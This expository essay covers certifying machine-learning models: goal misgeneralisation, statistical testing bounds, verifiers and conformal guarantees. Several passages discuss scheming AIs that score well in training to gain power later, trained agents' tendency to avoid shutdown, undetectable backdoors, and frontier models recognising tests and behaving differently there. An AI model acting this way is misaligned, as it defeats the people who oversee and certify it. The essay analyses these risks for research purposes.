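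In three small maze games, researchers varied the share of levels that separate the intended goal from its substitute. With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third. Other developers therefore cannot rely on the 2% that worked in CoinRun.

The regret-based methods usually needed fewer of these levels. In a game where the cheese is normally in the corner of the maze, all of them produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of training levels put it elsewhere. The best method made new levels by editing existing ones and used the exact maximum reward for each. It performed well in all three games at every nonzero share of levels that distinguish the goals that the team tried, down to one in 100,000.

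In most real tasks nobody knows the maximum reward, so the adversary has to estimate it from the best result so far. These estimates were inaccurate in the game with keys and chests, where agents seldom earned a high reward on the important levels by chance. As a result, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training.

The guarantee also covers only the levels that the adversary can produce, and it requires a correct reward on each of them. The designers must still make it possible for the adversary to produce levels with the coin in the middle, but they do not have to know which levels will expose a wrong goal.

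### Whether the number of bad solutions matters

If far more bad solutions than good ones fit the data, one might expect training to return a bad one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this reasoning in *Scheming AIs* (2023). A schemer, in his terms, is an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later. He puts the probability of scheming at 25% if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed AIs that are sophisticated enough for it. One argument for taking the possibility seriously relies on counting:

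1. An AI that performs well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as wanting the thing that training rewards.
2. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because good performance now would help it to pursue that goal later.
3. More of the possible high-scoring AIs are therefore schemers.
4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Critics reject the last step, arguing that the number of solutions is no evidence of which one training finds, and that by the same reasoning neural networks could not learn. Of all the functions that label every CIFAR-10 training photograph correctly, nearly all would get only about 10% of the test photographs right, yet Jordan's fully trained networks averaged 94%. Gradient descent is therefore evidently far from picking at random among the functions that fit.

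Carlsmith has similar doubts about what he calls the strict counting argument. He notes that people build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not a car. He imagines $2^{100}$ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the number of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to offset that ratio, and a large training run has far more steps.

Carlsmith is persuaded by the version he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for an AI to end up as a schemer and still score well, and nobody has a strong account of why training would avoid them all, so he gives the possibility substantial weight. He concedes that the argument is unprincipled and informal. Critics answer that it has the same flaw as the strict version, since there are also many ways for a network to memorise its training data without learning anything general.

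Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, formalise a related argument as a theorem. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. For CoinRun, this set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end. They then imagine that the agent enters a situation unlike any in training, where it can either shut down or carry on.

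Training never visited these new states, so swapping the rewards that a goal assigns to them does not affect how well the goal fits the training data. If shutting down is best under a goal, one can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent could visit repeatedly. An agent that gives enough weight to the future will then prefer to avoid shutdown. If there are nine such states, each goal that favours shutdown yields nine that favour avoiding it, so at least 90% of the goals in the set lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

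The count is sound, but it yields a prediction only if we also assume that training draws a goal from the set uniformly at random. Krakovna and Kramar list this assumption among the simplifications they would like later work to relax, and critics of counting arguments deny it.

The critics' evidence is also incomplete, because high test accuracy shows only that training favours functions that extend the pattern to new cases of the same kind. The CoinRun agent learned such a function and finished levels it had never seen, yet it had the wrong goal. Good generalisation within the training distribution rules out memorising solutions but does not show which of the others training will produce. CoinRun does not support the strict counting argument either, because a preference for the easier goal explains the result without any assumption about how many solutions there are of each kind.

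The Bayesian formula suggests a middle position. Counting matters to some extent, because a broad basin contains more parameter settings and so gets more weight, but this is a count of parameter settings rather than of goals, as in Carlsmith's argument. A million scheming goals that each needed very precise parameters could carry less weight than a single honest goal in a broad basin, or more. If gradient descent behaves roughly as the theory assumes, the dispute depends on the size of the basins, which can't be determined from a list of possible goals.

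### An attempt to reach a different solution

A developer who dislikes the solution that training favours could try to push training towards another with the same loss. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, working with the general misbehaviour that Schreiber and Goldstein had studied after narrow fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and varied the learning schedule between runs. The schedule sets how large the parameter adjustments are at each stage of training. Some schedules reduced the adjustments smoothly, while others repeatedly raised and lowered them, which might move training from one basin to another.

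Other language models then scored the answers to general questions from 0 to 100 for harmlessness and for agreement with human values. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of runs in which one had a lower training loss and a better score than the other. A large gap in scores would suggest that the better-scoring run had learned the financial advice equally well without becoming worse in general.

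Most of the apparent improvement was noise from a short test, as was most of the difference between Jordan's networks. The largest gaps were mostly between 14 and 19 points with only 24 test questions, but shrank to between 1.5 and 4.1 points with 200 or more. On the larger tests, runs that had learned the bad advice more thoroughly also tended to behave worse in general, whatever their schedule.

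The experiment covered one model and one dataset, and every run started from the same parameters. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the runs may all have reached the same solution, or different solutions with the same fault. A learning schedule is also an indirect way to search for other solutions. In their toy language, Reizinger and colleagues reached solutions with equal loss but different behaviour by adding a loss term for the behaviour itself. The schedules' failure suggests that training's preference is stable under small changes to the optimiser, but a better solution may still exist.

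Changes to the data seem to have more influence. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that this kind of misbehaviour is highly sensitive to minor properties of the training examples. The length of the responses in the training data largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, they could again make the models misbehave and recover repeatedly. A developer could see the quick cure in every retrained copy and still be wrong about its cause.

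## What can be shown about one frozen model

A frozen model is a single function, so its output depends only on its input. Training with other random seeds would have produced different runway detectors, but those are not on the aircraft and cannot cause it to miss a runway. By this argument, a certifier should examine the model and can ignore the alternatives.

Write $U$ for the population of cases that the model will meet in use. Its failure rate is then

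$$p(f) = P_{x \sim U}\big(f(x) \text{ is a failure}\big),$$

and the training procedure, the data and the seed do not appear in the formula. This supports the black-box approach of Durand and colleagues, which covers only models that always give the same output for the same input and learn nothing after release.

A certifier can learn about $p(f)$ by testing a sample of cases or by proving that the model behaves correctly on every case in some region.

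### What a clean test supports

Suppose testers draw $n$ independent cases from the conditions of use and the model fails on none of them. A model with failure rate $p$ has a probability of $(1-p)^n$ of doing this. Setting that probability to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model passes all $n$ test cases, the testers can report with 95% confidence that its failure rate $f$ is at most about $3/n$, because a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$. The calculation treats $f$ as fixed, and only the choice of test cases is random. It therefore works equally well for a neural network and a hand-written program, regardless of how many other models the training procedure could have returned.

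The runway detector's target was one failure in 10,000 approaches. Showing that it met this target would take about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure. If each of the nine flights in Xwing's final test counts as one approach, completing all nine without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below 28%.

Durand and colleagues try to use fewer tests. Their algorithm uses the results of earlier simulated approaches to choose the conditions for the next one, and fits a simple model of where the detector fails. It then weights the failures by how often each condition occurs. The estimate lacks the $3/n$ guarantee because it depends on the simulator and on the conditions the team chose to vary. If the team varied only distance and glide angle, a detector that fails in low sun could look safe.

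### One failure in a billion hours

The FAA's limit for catastrophic failures is about one per billion flight hours. If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of seeing none in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and setting this to 5% gives $t \approx 3/\lambda$. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets the limit, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one copy, or 342 years for a thousand copies running day and night.

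*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a NASA paper, made the same point about conventional software. It used a slightly stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing, so testers would wait about 1.1 million years to see one copy fail, or 114 years to see the first failure among 10,000 copies running at once.

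Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month needs only 16 days of testing. But a digital flight controller receives at least ten inputs a second, and nobody can lower that rate.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive. Certifiers of conventional software can rely on development assurance instead of statistical proof, but a certifier who judges a learned model only by its measured failure rate has no such substitute. Testing alone might therefore be enough to show that the runway detector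 meets its target, but not that a function whose failure would destroy the aircraft meets this requirement.

Littlewood and Strigini also work out what testers may believe after a clean test. If they start with no opinion about the system and it runs for $t_0$ hours without failing, the probability that it will survive another $t$ hours is

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

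The system therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it has already run. To have an even chance of a billion more hours, it must first run for a billion. Anyone who claims those odds after a shorter test must have started with a strong belief in the system's reliability. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, testers who want even odds of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand must believe the system has those odds before they start.

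The other models that training could have returned don't affect what $f$ does, but they do affect what a certifier can reasonably believe about $f$ before testing it. If most runs of a training procedure produce detectors that work in low sun, a new detector from that procedure probably works in low sun too. If only half the runs do, the chance is even until someone tests the new detector. A certifier who refuses to consider the procedure has only the test results, which support modest claims.

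Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers now let testers simulate very long periods of operation, so the larger doubt is whether the test equipment, and whatever decides which answers are right, can be trusted. A flight simulator can generate any number of landing approaches and record the runway's position in each, but a detector may behave differently on real photographs. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, that other writers had attributed to their earlier paper; how much testing can establish depends on the system and the budget.

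A designer who combines several less reliable parts to reach the billion-hour target can multiply their failure rates only if the parts fail independently, which Butler and Finelli show is hard to confirm. Durand and colleagues' detector, for example, is used with other safeguards, including independent position estimates from GPS and a monitor that checks whether the runway corners make geometric sense. Suppose three programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and the system fails when two of them fail together. If the programs failed independently, the system would fail about three times in ten billion hours. If it actually failed once in ten million hours, over 300 times as often, a century of testing would still probably not reveal the difference.

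### The price of picking the best candidate

The $3/n$ rule assumes that the maker chose the model before the test. Like the bank choosing among lending models, a maker who submits the best of many tested candidates may have picked one that was only lucky. Of 1,000 models that each have a failure rate of $3/n$, about 50 will finish the test without a failure.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the correction for ordinary error rates. For one model chosen in advance, it limits the chance that the error rate on $n$ independent test cases, $\hat R(f)$, is far from the true error rate $R(f)$:

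$$P\big(|\hat R(f) - R(f)| > t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

With $K$ candidates, the chance that at least one of them has a misleading score is at most $K$ times as large. Setting $2Ke^{-2nt^2}$ to 5% and solving for $t$ gives a margin that holds for every candidate at once, and so for whichever one the maker picks:

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40K)}{2n}}.$$

By the same reasoning, the bound after a clean test changes from $3/n$ to $\ln(20K)/n$. The results for a test set of 10,000 cases are as follows.

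| Candidates compared ($K$) | Margin on the error rate, in percentage points | Highest plausible failure rate if the chosen model never failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.10% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 | 0.17% |

The margin widens slowly as $K$ grows because it depends on the logarithm of $K$. Even so, a maker with 1,000 candidates would need nearly three times as many test cases to restore a margin of 1.4 points. Choosing among the candidates on one set of cases and testing only the winner on another usually takes fewer cases. Jordan's results suggest that searching among fully trained copies that differ only in seed will gain little anyway.

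$K$ must include every model that the developers tried on the test set, including those they discarded. If a certification team tells the developers only that a model failed, each new model they submit adds one to $K$. Durand and colleagues would let the team also return evaluation results and describe in general terms where a model fails. This feedback helps developers fix real faults, but it also lets them fit the next model to the test, so the number of submissions then understates the allowance needed for repeated testing.

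### Proof over a whole region

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a requirement on every input in a region. Consider a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, which computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

The requirement is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. Testing cannot establish this, because the region contains infinitely many points, so a verifier works with ranges:

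1. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 1, and $y$ lies between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove the requirement, because it ignores the fact that $h_1$ and $h_2$ cannot both be large.
2. The verifier splits the region in two. Where $x_1 \ge x_2$, $h_2$ is zero and $y = x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 1.
3. In the other part, $h_1$ is zero and $y = x_2 - x_1$, which is also at most 1. The requirement therefore holds everywhere.

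A larger network may need splits on many neurons, and each split can double the number of pieces. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best current tools limit the number of pieces by calculating tighter ranges. The organisers gave each tool a network, a requirement and a time limit. The tool could prove that the network met the requirement, find an input that violated it, or run out of time. The table describes some of the tasks.

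| Network | Size | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Turn advice for avoiding other aircraft | 45 networks with 300 neurons each | Ten properties of the advice over ranges of five measurements |
| Vision transformers for small photographs | Two or three layers | Same label if any colour values change by up to 1/255 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million parameters | Same label after changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |
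| Indoor object recognition | Four or six convolutional layers | Same label after tiny camera movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a proof is, since a proof about one altered pixel covers a very small region of inputs even when the network is enormous. In most of these image tasks, the proof covers only images that differ slightly from particular photographs.

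Makers can train a network to be easier to verify, but the network will be less accurate. One network in the competition report correctly classified 83.5% of CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with about 94% for Jordan's networks. For 66.0% of the photographs, the winning verifier proved that no change of up to 2/255 in the colour values would cause a misclassification. It could not decide within 1,000 seconds for another 6.6%. A wider version of the network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the verifier certified only 60.3% of the photographs and left 14.3% undecided.

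Verifiers also have bugs. The competition winner settled 3,164 tasks and had one verdict that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample, while the fourth-placed tool had 94. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a verdict very close to the limit can depend on the software that runs the network. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that another program can check.

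### Checking every input

If the number of possible inputs is finite and not too large, a maker can check them all. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for simplified versions of a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The system's designers had already calculated the best advice for each combination of measurements and put it in a table. For the full system, even a reduced table needs at least 4 gibibytes of memory, while a recent flight computer has about half a gibibyte. A neural network can store nearly the same advice in much less space, but it makes some mistakes. A Safety Net corrects them:

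1. Train networks to reproduce the advice in the table.
2. Run them on every entry in the table and compare the answers.
3. Save each entry that a network gets wrong, with the right advice, in a smaller correction table.
4. In flight, round the measurements to the nearest entry, look in the correction table first, and use the network only if the entry is not there.

For the horizontal system, 40 networks reproduced 99.65% of about 2.2 million table entries. For the vertical system, nine networks reproduced 97.77% of about 36.5 million. With their correction tables, both systems give the original table's advice for every entry, and they take up 4.8 and 223 mebibytes respectively.

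Christensen and colleagues trained each design five times. The number of mistakes varied between runs, but this affected only the size of the correction table. A system built from a worse run is larger but still gives the right advice, so even their worst network could be certified. Keeping the best of the five runs did not weaken the guarantee statistically, because the check covers every entry rather than a sample. The frozen-model argument succeeds completely in this case, since certification does not require knowing which model training will return.

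The guarantee covers only the table's entries. Real measurements fall between them, and the original system blends the values of neighbouring entries, whereas a Safety Net rounds to the nearest entry. The demonstration also fixed both aircraft's speeds in the horizontal system. Christensen and colleagues estimate that one part of a full-scale version would have about 1.2 billion entries, compared with 53,792 in theirs. Since the method proves agreement with the table, a mistake in the table would carry over into the certified system.

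Safety Nets and verifiers both require a written requirement and a bounded set of inputs. The collision-avoidance table gave the right answer for every input, but no such table exists for photographs of runways. Listing every possible photograph is also infeasible, since there are about $10^{30}$ possible black-and-white images of just ten by ten pixels.

One partial solution is to generate the images with a second network. For a task in the 2026 competition, researchers joined an image generator to a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The combined network takes as inputs the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, so a verifier can search their whole range. The proof then covers every image the generator can produce, though a real camera may produce others. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal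 description of a product and its environment, and that the real product may not match that description.

### What the certificate leaves open

A frozen model can pass all its tests and still behave badly in a way that no one thought to test. A certifier with one of Ginjala and colleagues' six speech recognisers and only the audiobook test could not know whether it was the best or the worst of them on Common Voice. Testing it on Common Voice would have shown how well it performed there, without anyone training the other five. The frozen-model argument is therefore right that the other models are unnecessary once someone has thought to run that test. However, the disagreement between the six models shows that the audiobook test did not determine how well a model would perform on Common Voice.

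In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if standard digital signatures are secure, a dishonest trainer can give a model bad behaviour that no feasible amount of input-output testing will find.

Tests of language models may also fail to meet the $3/n$ rule's requirement that test cases resemble ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that some frontier models now identify inputs as likely tests, so their answers there may not represent their answers to real users. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked such awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, but in the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how the model's behaviour changed. The model's parameters are the same in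 tests and ordinary use, but the test inputs contain signs of a test that real requests lack.

The certificate also lapses when the maker replaces the model with a retrained one, because it covers only the old model. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem in ordinary software, where a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity. They saw no way to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Likewise, a clean record for the old model is weak evidence about the new one unless the certifier also knows something about the procedure that produced both.

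How much work it takes to renew the certificate depends on the evidence behind it. At the speed Christensen and colleagues measured, running the vertical collision-avoidance system on every entry would take about half an hour. A certifier can also run a new runway detector on the old test images, provided the developers have never seen them, but each release then counts as another candidate. After ten releases, the bound for a test with no failures rises from $3/n$ to $5.3/n$. Testing on new flights avoids this increase but takes far longer. Xwing's cargo fleet made a little over 400 flights a week, so 30,000 new approaches would take more than a year, and a maker that retrains every few months would replace each detector before its test was complete.

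## What can be shown about a training procedure

A certifier could try to approve the training procedure instead of certifying every retrained detector. One approval would then cover every detector the procedure produces, much as an inspector can approve a bolt factory without testing every bolt. That approval would also give the certifier some reason to trust a new detector before its long test is over.

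### An average over models

The usual way to score a procedure is to average the expected loss of the models it returns. If $D_n$ is a fresh training set of $n$ cases and $s$ is a random seed, the risk of the procedure is

$$R_n(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D_n,\,s}\big[R(A(D_n, s))\big].$$

Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, distinguish $R_n(A)$ from $R(f)$, the risk of one model. They point out that people often confuse the two, for example by claiming that a method works well on a problem after testing only one model it produced. A company about to deploy a model needs to know $R(f)$, while a researcher proposing a new method is making a claim about $R_n(A)$.

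A low average does not guarantee that any particular model is good. All three procedures below have a risk of 1%.

| What the procedure returns | Chance that 20 retrainings include a bad model |
|---|---|
| Every model errs on 1% of cases | 0% |
| One model in 10 errs on 10% of cases, and the rest never err | 88% |
| One model in 100 errs on every case, and the rest never err | 18% |

An ordinary held-out test would expose a model that is always wrong. The danger is greater when the loss counts failures on cases the test leaves out, such as landings into a low sun.

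### How little running a procedure reveals

Luo and Barber study a tester who can run a procedure but cannot read its code. The tester has $N$ labelled cases and may run the procedure any number of times, on any selection of those cases or on artificial data, and examine every resulting model. The tester then either certifies that the procedure's risk $R_n(A)$ is below a limit $\tau$ or declines to. A test is valid if, for every procedure and population with $R_n(A) \geq \tau$, the probability of certification is at most $\alpha$.

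They prove that when the loss has a maximum and there are infinitely many possible cases, every valid test satisfies

$$P(\text{certify } A) \le \alpha\left(1 + \frac{\tau' - R_n(A)}{R_{\max} - \tau'}\right)^{N/n}, \qquad \tau' = \tau\left(1 + \frac{1/\alpha - 1}{N}\right).$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the highest risk any function could have on the population, and the formula applies when $R_{\max} > \tau'$. If the right side exceeds 1, the bound rules nothing out. If the loss has no maximum, as with squared error on unbounded quantities, no valid test can certify a good procedure with probability above $\alpha$.

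The formula is simpler for a perfect procedure on a task where every case has one right answer. Then $R_n(A) = 0$ and $R_{\max} = 1$. When $N$ is large, $\tau'$ is almost equal to $\tau$, so the probability of certifying is at most about $\alpha/(1-\tau)^{N/n}$. The table gives this bound for $\alpha = 5\%$.

| Labelled cases available | To show risk below 50% | To show risk below 10% | To show risk below 1% |
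|---|---|---|---|
| $N = 2n$ | 20% | 6.2% | 5.1% |
| $N = 10n$ | 100% | 14% | 5.5% |
| $N = 100n$ | 100% | 100% | 14% |
| $N = 300n$ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose a maker has 20,000 labelled photographs and trains on 10,000 at a time, so that $N$ is twice $n$. Even if its procedure is perfect, no valid test has more than a 6.2% chance of certifying that the risk is below 10%. A tester who ignored the photographs and certified 5% of procedures at random would do almost as well. The same photographs are ample for judging one model, because the maker can train it on half of them and use the other half to measure its error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

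To see why the limit exists, suppose a procedure returns a perfect model unless its training set contains at least one case of a certain rare kind, in which case it returns a model that is always wrong. If the rare kind makes up a share $q$ of the population, a fresh training set contains none with probability $(1-q)^n$. If $q$ is chosen so that this probability equals $1-\tau$, the procedure's risk is at least $\tau$, so a valid test can certify it with probability at most $\alpha$.

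The tester's own $N$ cases contain none of the rare kind with probability $(1-q)^N = (1-\tau)^{N/n}$. When that happens, every training run looks perfect, and artificial data do not help because the tester does not know what the rare kind looks like. The tester therefore certifies the flawed procedure as often as a perfect one. If $w$ is the probability of certifying a perfect procedure, then

$$w\,(1-\tau)^{N/n} \le \alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad w \le \frac{\alpha}{(1-\tau)^{N/n}}.$$

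Luo and Barber also describe a simple test that comes close to the limit when every answer is either right or wrong:

1. Divide the cases into batches of $n+1$.
2. In each batch, train a model on $n$ cases and try it on the one left over.
3. Count the mistakes, and certify only if a procedure with risk $\tau$ would do this well with probability at most $\alpha$.

With two batches and a limit of 50%, a procedure exactly at the limit gets both test cases right a quarter of the time. To keep false certificates to 5%, the tester can certify only a random one in five of the procedures that get both right. A perfect procedure therefore passes 20% of the time, as in the table. This test uses each case once and tries each model on a single case. The theorem shows that the chance of certifying cannot be raised by much through cross-validation, which reuses the same data by holding out a different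 part in each run, or any similar refinement.

The simple test needs 299 batches without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that a procedure's risk is below 1%. Xwing trained and chose its detector using 27,509 real photographs. Testing its procedure with batches of that size would take about 8.2 million photographs, even if every photograph counted as an independent case.

Few real procedures collapse because of one unlucky training case. The theorem applies to a tester who assumes nothing, and a certifier who knows how the training works may have good reason to dismiss the hidden flaw. But that reason must come from understanding the procedure, because the test runs cannot rule the flaw out. Similarly, if a maker changes its optimiser, running both versions on limited data cannot show that the new procedure is better on average.

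### When stability helps

One natural assumption is algorithmic stability, which means that removing one training case barely changes the result. Let $f_n$ be the model trained on all $n$ cases and $f_n^{-j}$ the model trained without case $j$. Luo and Barber measure instability by the average change in loss on a new case $(x, y)$, for whichever position $j$ in the training set matters most:

$$\beta = \max_j\ \mathbb{E}\,\big|\ell(f_n(x), y) - \ell(f_n^{-j}(x), y)\big|.$$

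For a procedure without random choices, they show that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|R(f_n) - R_n(A)\big| \le 2n\beta.$$

If $\beta$ is much smaller than $1/n$, every training set gives a model with nearly the same risk, so testing one model is enough to score the procedure. With 10,000 training cases, $\beta$ must be at most one in two million to keep the typical gap within one percentage point this way.

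A weaker stability assumption does not help. Suppose the tester knows only that removing one of the 10,000 cases changes whether the model is right on at most one new case in 5,000. Luo and Barber proved that the original limit still applies in full, even with this much stability. The tester also cannot easily confirm stability by experiment, because Kim and Barber proved in 2023 that tests of stability face a similar limit.

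Neural networks seem to be far from stable in this sense. A tiny change to one starting parameter changed about 5% of the answers Jordan's networks gave on the CIFAR-10 photographs. If removing one of the 50,000 training photographs disturbed training as much, $\beta$ would be thousands of times too large. But Jordan ran the procedure tens of thousands of times and found that the networks had almost identical accuracy on new photographs of the same kind. A procedure can therefore have a steady risk even if its answers to individual cases are not stable.

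### Sampling the seeds

Jordan could run so many trials because he kept the data fixed and changed only the seed. The theorem's limit comes from a shortage of data, so it doesn't apply to trials of this kind. A certifier who wants to know how $A(D, s)$ varies with $s$ for a fixed $D$ can draw as many new seeds as the computing budget allows.

Let $q$ now be the share of seeds that give an unacceptable model. As in a clean test of one model, ruling out $q \ge 1\%$ with 95% confidence takes $m$ acceptable results in a row, where

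$$0.99^m \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

so the certifier needs 299 acceptable retrainings in a row. A certifier who plans to tolerate one unacceptable copy needs 473. The number 299 also came up in the simple test of a procedure's risk, and for the same reason, since both involve a run of independent trials with a 1% limit. The difference is that each trial there used up a fresh training set, while each one here uses only computing time.

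| Acceptable retrainings, with no failures | Highest plausible share of bad seeds (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Studies with six or ten copies can therefore prove that seeds matter, since that takes only two clearly different copies, but they cannot show that bad seeds are rare. The calculation also depends on what "acceptable" means. If the certifier never tests the detectors in low sun, all 299 copies could be judged acceptable and still fail there. The result covers only the data used in the retrainings, so when the maker adds next month's photographs, $D$ changes and a new set of copies has to be trained and tested.

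Training a small network 299 times may take an afternoon, but 299 runs are infeasible for the largest models. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites estimates of $60 million to $120 million for one training run of a model like the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. At that price, 299 runs would cost about $18 billion to $36 billion.

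A developer that can afford only one training run learns almost nothing about how its results vary with the random seed, since one acceptable model is consistent with a procedure that produces unacceptable models 94% of the time. This hardly matters if the developer will never train another model like this one, because the certifier can test the model itself, but any successor will need its own tests.

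Two substitutes take less computation than repeating the whole training procedure, but each provides weaker evidence. The developer can repeat only the fine-tuning, starting from the same pretrained model. D'Amour and colleagues found that BERT copies from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other, so 299 good fine-tunings could share a fault that would be absent with another pretraining run. The developer can also retrain a small version of the model many times, but Fehlauer and colleagues found that seeds affect small and large language models differently, so the small model's results may not carry over.

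### Guarantees that hold on average

Some methods come with mathematical guarantees that require no retraining. Many of them are also averages, so it matters what they average over.

Conformal prediction puts ranges around forecasts and guarantees how often those ranges contain the right answer. In the simplest version, split conformal prediction, the maker trains a model on part of the data and records the size of its errors on the rest. With 99 held-out cases and a target of 90%, the range extends as far on either side of each forecast as the 90th smallest error. A new case's error is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions among the recorded errors, so it lies within the range 90% of the time.

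That 90%, known as the coverage, is an average over training sets as well as over new cases. Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, describe how misleading this average can be. If nine training sets in ten gave ranges that always contained the answer and the tenth gave ranges that never did, the coverage would still be 90%. The guarantee would be valid, but a hospital that happened to draw the tenth training set would have a useless system.

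Whether this can happen depends on the version. In split conformal prediction, Vladimir Vovk proved in 2012 that with $n_1$ held-out cases and probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of new answers outside the range is at most

$$\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n_1}}.$$

With 1,000 held-out cases and a 90% target, the hospital can be 95% confident that its own coverage is at least 86%. The proof depends on the model being fixed before the held-out cases come in, so the strong guarantee is a test of one fixed model.

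Two other versions, full conformal prediction and the jackknife+, use the data more fully by retraining the model many times instead of holding part of the data back. Bian and Barber prove that these versions have no such protection in general. For any continuous population of inputs, they construct a procedure that comes close to the worst case. With a million training cases and a 90% target, more than 7% of training sets would give ranges that almost never contained the answer. Stability helps more here than it does with a procedure's risk. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) credits Bian and Barber with the conjecture that stability might be enough to ensure coverage for the training set actually drawn, and reports that it is.

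*Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) gives the most relevant result for a maker that retrains continually. The result covers a sequence of models trained as data arrive, and it holds for the data the maker actually received. Coverage is at least about $1-2\alpha$ at every point in the sequence, even if the maker looks at the data before deciding when to stop, so a 90% target ensures roughly 80% coverage. But the result assumes that all the data come independently from one unchanging population, and makers often retrain because the population has changed.

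PAC-Bayes bounds also cover many models at once. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, presents them as an extension of the allowance for choosing among $K$ candidates. The designer spreads weight over the possible models before seeing the data, in a distribution $\pi$, and again afterwards, in a distribution $\rho$. In one common form, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

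$$\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\rho}[R(f)] \le \mathbb{E}_{f\sim\rho}[\hat R(f)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

$\hat R(f)$ is the error rate on the training data, so the designer need not hold any cases back. $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the data moved the weights. If $\pi$ gives $K$ models equal probability and $\rho$ puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is $\ln K$, the same penalty as before for choosing among $K$ candidates. With 50,000 training cases, a training error of 2%, a divergence of 500 and $\delta = 5\%$, the bound is about 9%.

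The left side is the average error of models drawn at random from $\rho$. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, object that many applications need one fixed model, since a patient should not get a different diagnosis each time the system runs. An average error of 1% gives some protection, because it means that at most a tenth of the models, weighted by $\rho$, can err on 10% of cases or more. But the bound does not show whether the model a hospital uses is one of them.

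A guarantee about average error can be turned into one about a single system. A weighted majority vote can be wrong only when at least half the weight is on models that are wrong, so its error rate is at most twice the weighted average. Leblanc and Germain improve on this factor of two, though getting a better guarantee sometimes reduces accuracy. The bounds discussed in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) apply to one model drawn at random from $\rho$. If a maker draws twenty models and keeps its favourite, that guarantee no longer holds unless the maker adjusts the bound for the choice.

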